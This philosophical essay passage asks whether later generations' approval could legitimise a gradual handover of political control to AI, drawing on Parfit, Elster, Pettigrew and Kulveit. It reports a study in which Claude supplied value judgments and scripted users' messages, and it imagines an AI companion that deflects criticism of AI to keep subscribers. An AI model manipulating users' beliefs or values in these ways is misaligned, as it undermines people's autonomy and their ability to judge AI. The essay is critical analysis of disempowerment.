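Parfit describes a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a disease that will disable their children unless doctors treat it. The second would test women who plan to conceive for a different disease, which would also disable their children, and tell those who have it to wait two months until it passes. Either programme would lead to a thousand more healthy children and a thousand fewer disabled ones being born each year. The first would help particular children, while the second would change which children are born, so no child would be worse off without it. Parfit thought the two programmes were equally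 worthwhile. If he is right, leaving later generations a worse world is no more acceptable when the choice also changes who is born.

The woman in year 200 also has complaints that don't depend on such a comparison. If AI systems, or the few people who own them, deny her any say in the laws she lives under, they wrong her then, whatever led to her birth. Many people born into slavery would never have existed if slavery hadn't brought their parents together, but that didn't excuse their owners.

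### Agreeing after the event

If later people can't consent beforehand, perhaps it is enough that they approve afterwards. The law has a version of this called ratification. When an agent signs a contract without permission, the person he claimed to act for can adopt it later, and it then binds her as if she had authorised it. She must know the important facts and be free to refuse.

Traditionally, a person must also have existed when a contract was signed on her behalf to ratify it later. In *Kelner v Baxter*, an English case from 1866, some businessmen bought wine on behalf of a hotel company they hadn't yet set up. The company approved the purchase once it existed, but collapsed before paying. The court decided that a company couldn't ratify a contract made before it existed, so the businessmen had to pay. This legal rule doesn't settle the ethical question, but it sensibly places responsibility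 on the people who acted. The last generation may be delighted with what its ancestors did, but the ancestors will still have made the decision.

In ethics, later approval sometimes counts for more than an earlier objection. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), justified parents' power over children partly by future-oriented consent, meaning what a child will come to welcome. A four-year-old who is too young to judge a vaccination may scream at it but be glad of it at twenty. Replacement by AI is different because the people at the beginning can judge it well, and the people who approve at the end are different people.

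This difference limits what later approval can do. If a city demolishes a woman's house to make a park, the children who play there fifty years later may be sincerely grateful, but they can't forgive the demolition on her behalf. They can only say that they have no complaint of their own.

### Sour grapes and changed selves

Even when people speak only for themselves, their approval may not mean much. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster analysed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person intending it. He contrasted it with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want only what she can have, as the Stoics advised.

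Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A man who prefers whichever of the city or the country he currently lives in is adapting. If he has tried both and still prefers the country wherever he lives, he has learned something about himself. People who lost political power to AI systems and said they didn't miss it might have adapted, or they might have learned that they are happier without politics, which can be tedious. One could find out by giving them their power back and seeing whether they still wanted to be rid of it.

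Deciding what to do before the change is harder. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers people who face a choice that will change what they value, such as whether to become a parent. He proposes that they give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves, and choose the option that does best overall.

Pettigrew writes about single lives, and extending his method to generations creates a problem because the answer can depend on how many generations we count. Suppose that if humans keep control, today's generation rates the result at 8 out of 10 and each later generation rates it at 6. If humans hand over control, today's generation rates the result at 2, but later generations grow up with AI rule and rate it at 9. If we weight generations equally and count only today's and the next, keeping control scores higher, by 14 to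 11. If we count today's generation and twelve later ones, handing over control scores higher, by 110 to 80.

The handover is no better in the second calculation than in the first, but it wins the second because there are more people whose values it has shaped. Later generations could be given less weight, but in this example the handover still wins unless each of them counts for less than a sixth as much as people today. A process that made people easier to please would score even higher, so we need to consider how people came to give their ratings as well as the ratings themselves.

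### Testing later approval

The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that people's belief that a government is justified doesn't count in its favour if the government produced that belief by coercing them. AI systems could produce acceptance without coercing anyone, so it is more useful here to apply a broader test and ask whether people would still approve if they knew how their values were formed.

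Two men might both approve of AI judges. One has compared their verdicts with those of human judges and read what their critics say. The other has spent years talking to an AI companion that changed the subject whenever he mentioned such criticism, because its designers had found that people who worried about AI cancelled their subscriptions. Learning how they had come to their views would give the second man a strong reason to reconsider and the first man none. If the second man then looked into the matter and still approved, his approval would deserve more respect than it did before.

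A sufficiently thorough process could also make people indifferent to where their values came from, and they would then pass the test too easily. It is therefore better to ask people after they have spent some time away from the influence. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who did were slightly happier on average, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended. Some of their earlier use apparently reflected habit more than a settled preference.

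Researchers could run the same experiment with AI advice and tell half the participants how developers had trained the system. If a society had become so dependent on AI that nobody could take part, it would be hard to tell whether its members really approved or had just stopped wanting what they could no longer have.

The closest existing evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but was more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations, Claude told users whether their partner was in the wrong, or wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

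Users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. But ratings fell below the usual level when the AI system had supplied value judgments or scripted users' actions and there were signs that users had acted on the advice. Users who had come to believe something false and acted on it still rated the conversations highly.

This is a useful warning about immediate approval. Some people seem to have changed their minds once they could see the results, as one would hope if they were able to reflect. Those with false beliefs didn't, presumably because the beliefs also affected how they judged the results. The ratings come from the minority of users who leave them, and the study only follows conversations, so it can't show how someone would feel about AI after relying on it for twenty years.

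### Successionism as a way to feel better

The same test applies to people who already approve of replacement. In an essay on successionism, Kulveit tries to explain why the idea spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build AI have usually heard that it could end humanity, and they want to think of themselves as good. Even those who don't expect a disaster may be sad that machines will outdo them at everything they are proud of. Kulveit thinks this tension makes people receptive to any story that removes it, and that the tension is strongest among those who work closest to advanced AI.

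Successionism removes the tension. If AI systems are humanity's worthy heirs, then the person building them is a hero, and the end of humanity is a success. Kulveit lists older ideas that people can build this story from, including disgust at human cruelty, the comparison of AI systems to children, and the belief that history has a direction and nobody can stop it. He adds that AI systems now pass on milder versions, such as talk of partnership between humans and machines. If so, AI systems would be a direct source of some of the approval they receive.

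Explaining why someone believes something doesn't refute the belief. A doctor may believe in a treatment partly because she sells it, and the treatment may still work. There is an equally unflattering explanation for why people fear AI, which is that they get to feel they know a terrible secret and might save the world. Kulveit says openly that he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and it is a reason for caution when a writer offers psychological explanations only for views he rejects. He supports his account with quotations and a plausible mechanism, but no survey or experiment.

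His account is more useful for checking one's own beliefs than for arguing against other people's. An engineer could ask himself whether he thought humans should make way for AI before he took a job building it, and whether he would still think so if he left. If the belief disappears once he notices how much guilt it spares him, it was never good evidence that replacement is acceptable. If he can state and defend each of Shiller's premises, his motives no longer matter and the premises have to be judged on their merits. In either case, he can speak only for himself. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could therefore get their way only by force or trickery.

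### Nobody chose their own upbringing

A defender of slow replacement can reply that this asks too much, because nobody consents to the process that forms their values. Children learn a language, a religion and a set of manners before they can judge any of them, and Hanson argues that values have drifted in this way for as long as there have been cultures. A woman who grew up in a democracy probably approves of democracy because her parents and teachers did. If outside influence made approval worthless, her approval would be worthless too, and so would the wish to keep humanity in charge.

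But values can have outside causes and still pass the test, as long as the person keeps them after learning about those causes. When this woman discovers that her school taught her to admire elections, she can read people who despise them, visit countries that don't hold them, and vote for a different curriculum. She also grew up among parents, friends, priests and advertisers who contradicted one another, and none of them controlled everything she heard.

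Some medieval serfs were in a worse position. Their lord appointed the priest, who taught them that God had made some people serfs. Such a serf may have sincerely approved of serfdom, but hardly anyone now would say that his approval made it legitimate. So the reply is right that people's values have always been formed without their consent, but it doesn't follow that all approval is equally good.

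People who grow up with AI could resemble either the woman or the serf. If they use many AI systems that disagree with each other, and also have human teachers and friends, they may be able to judge AI at least as well as the woman can judge democracy. If systems from a few companies are their teachers and companions, and also answer their questions about whether to trust those systems, they are closer to the serf.

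The pace of replacement affects how well people could judge it afterward. After a five-year replacement, nearly every surviving adult would remember life before it and would have formed most of her values by then, so she could compare the two, but she would have had little time to think about it. After three hundred years, people would have had plenty of time to think, but nobody would remember life under human government. A slow replacement could reduce this problem by leaving some towns under human government, with enough power to stay that way, and letting people move in and out freely. Someone in year 300 could then live for a while in a town that had never handed control to AI, and decide which way of life she preferred.
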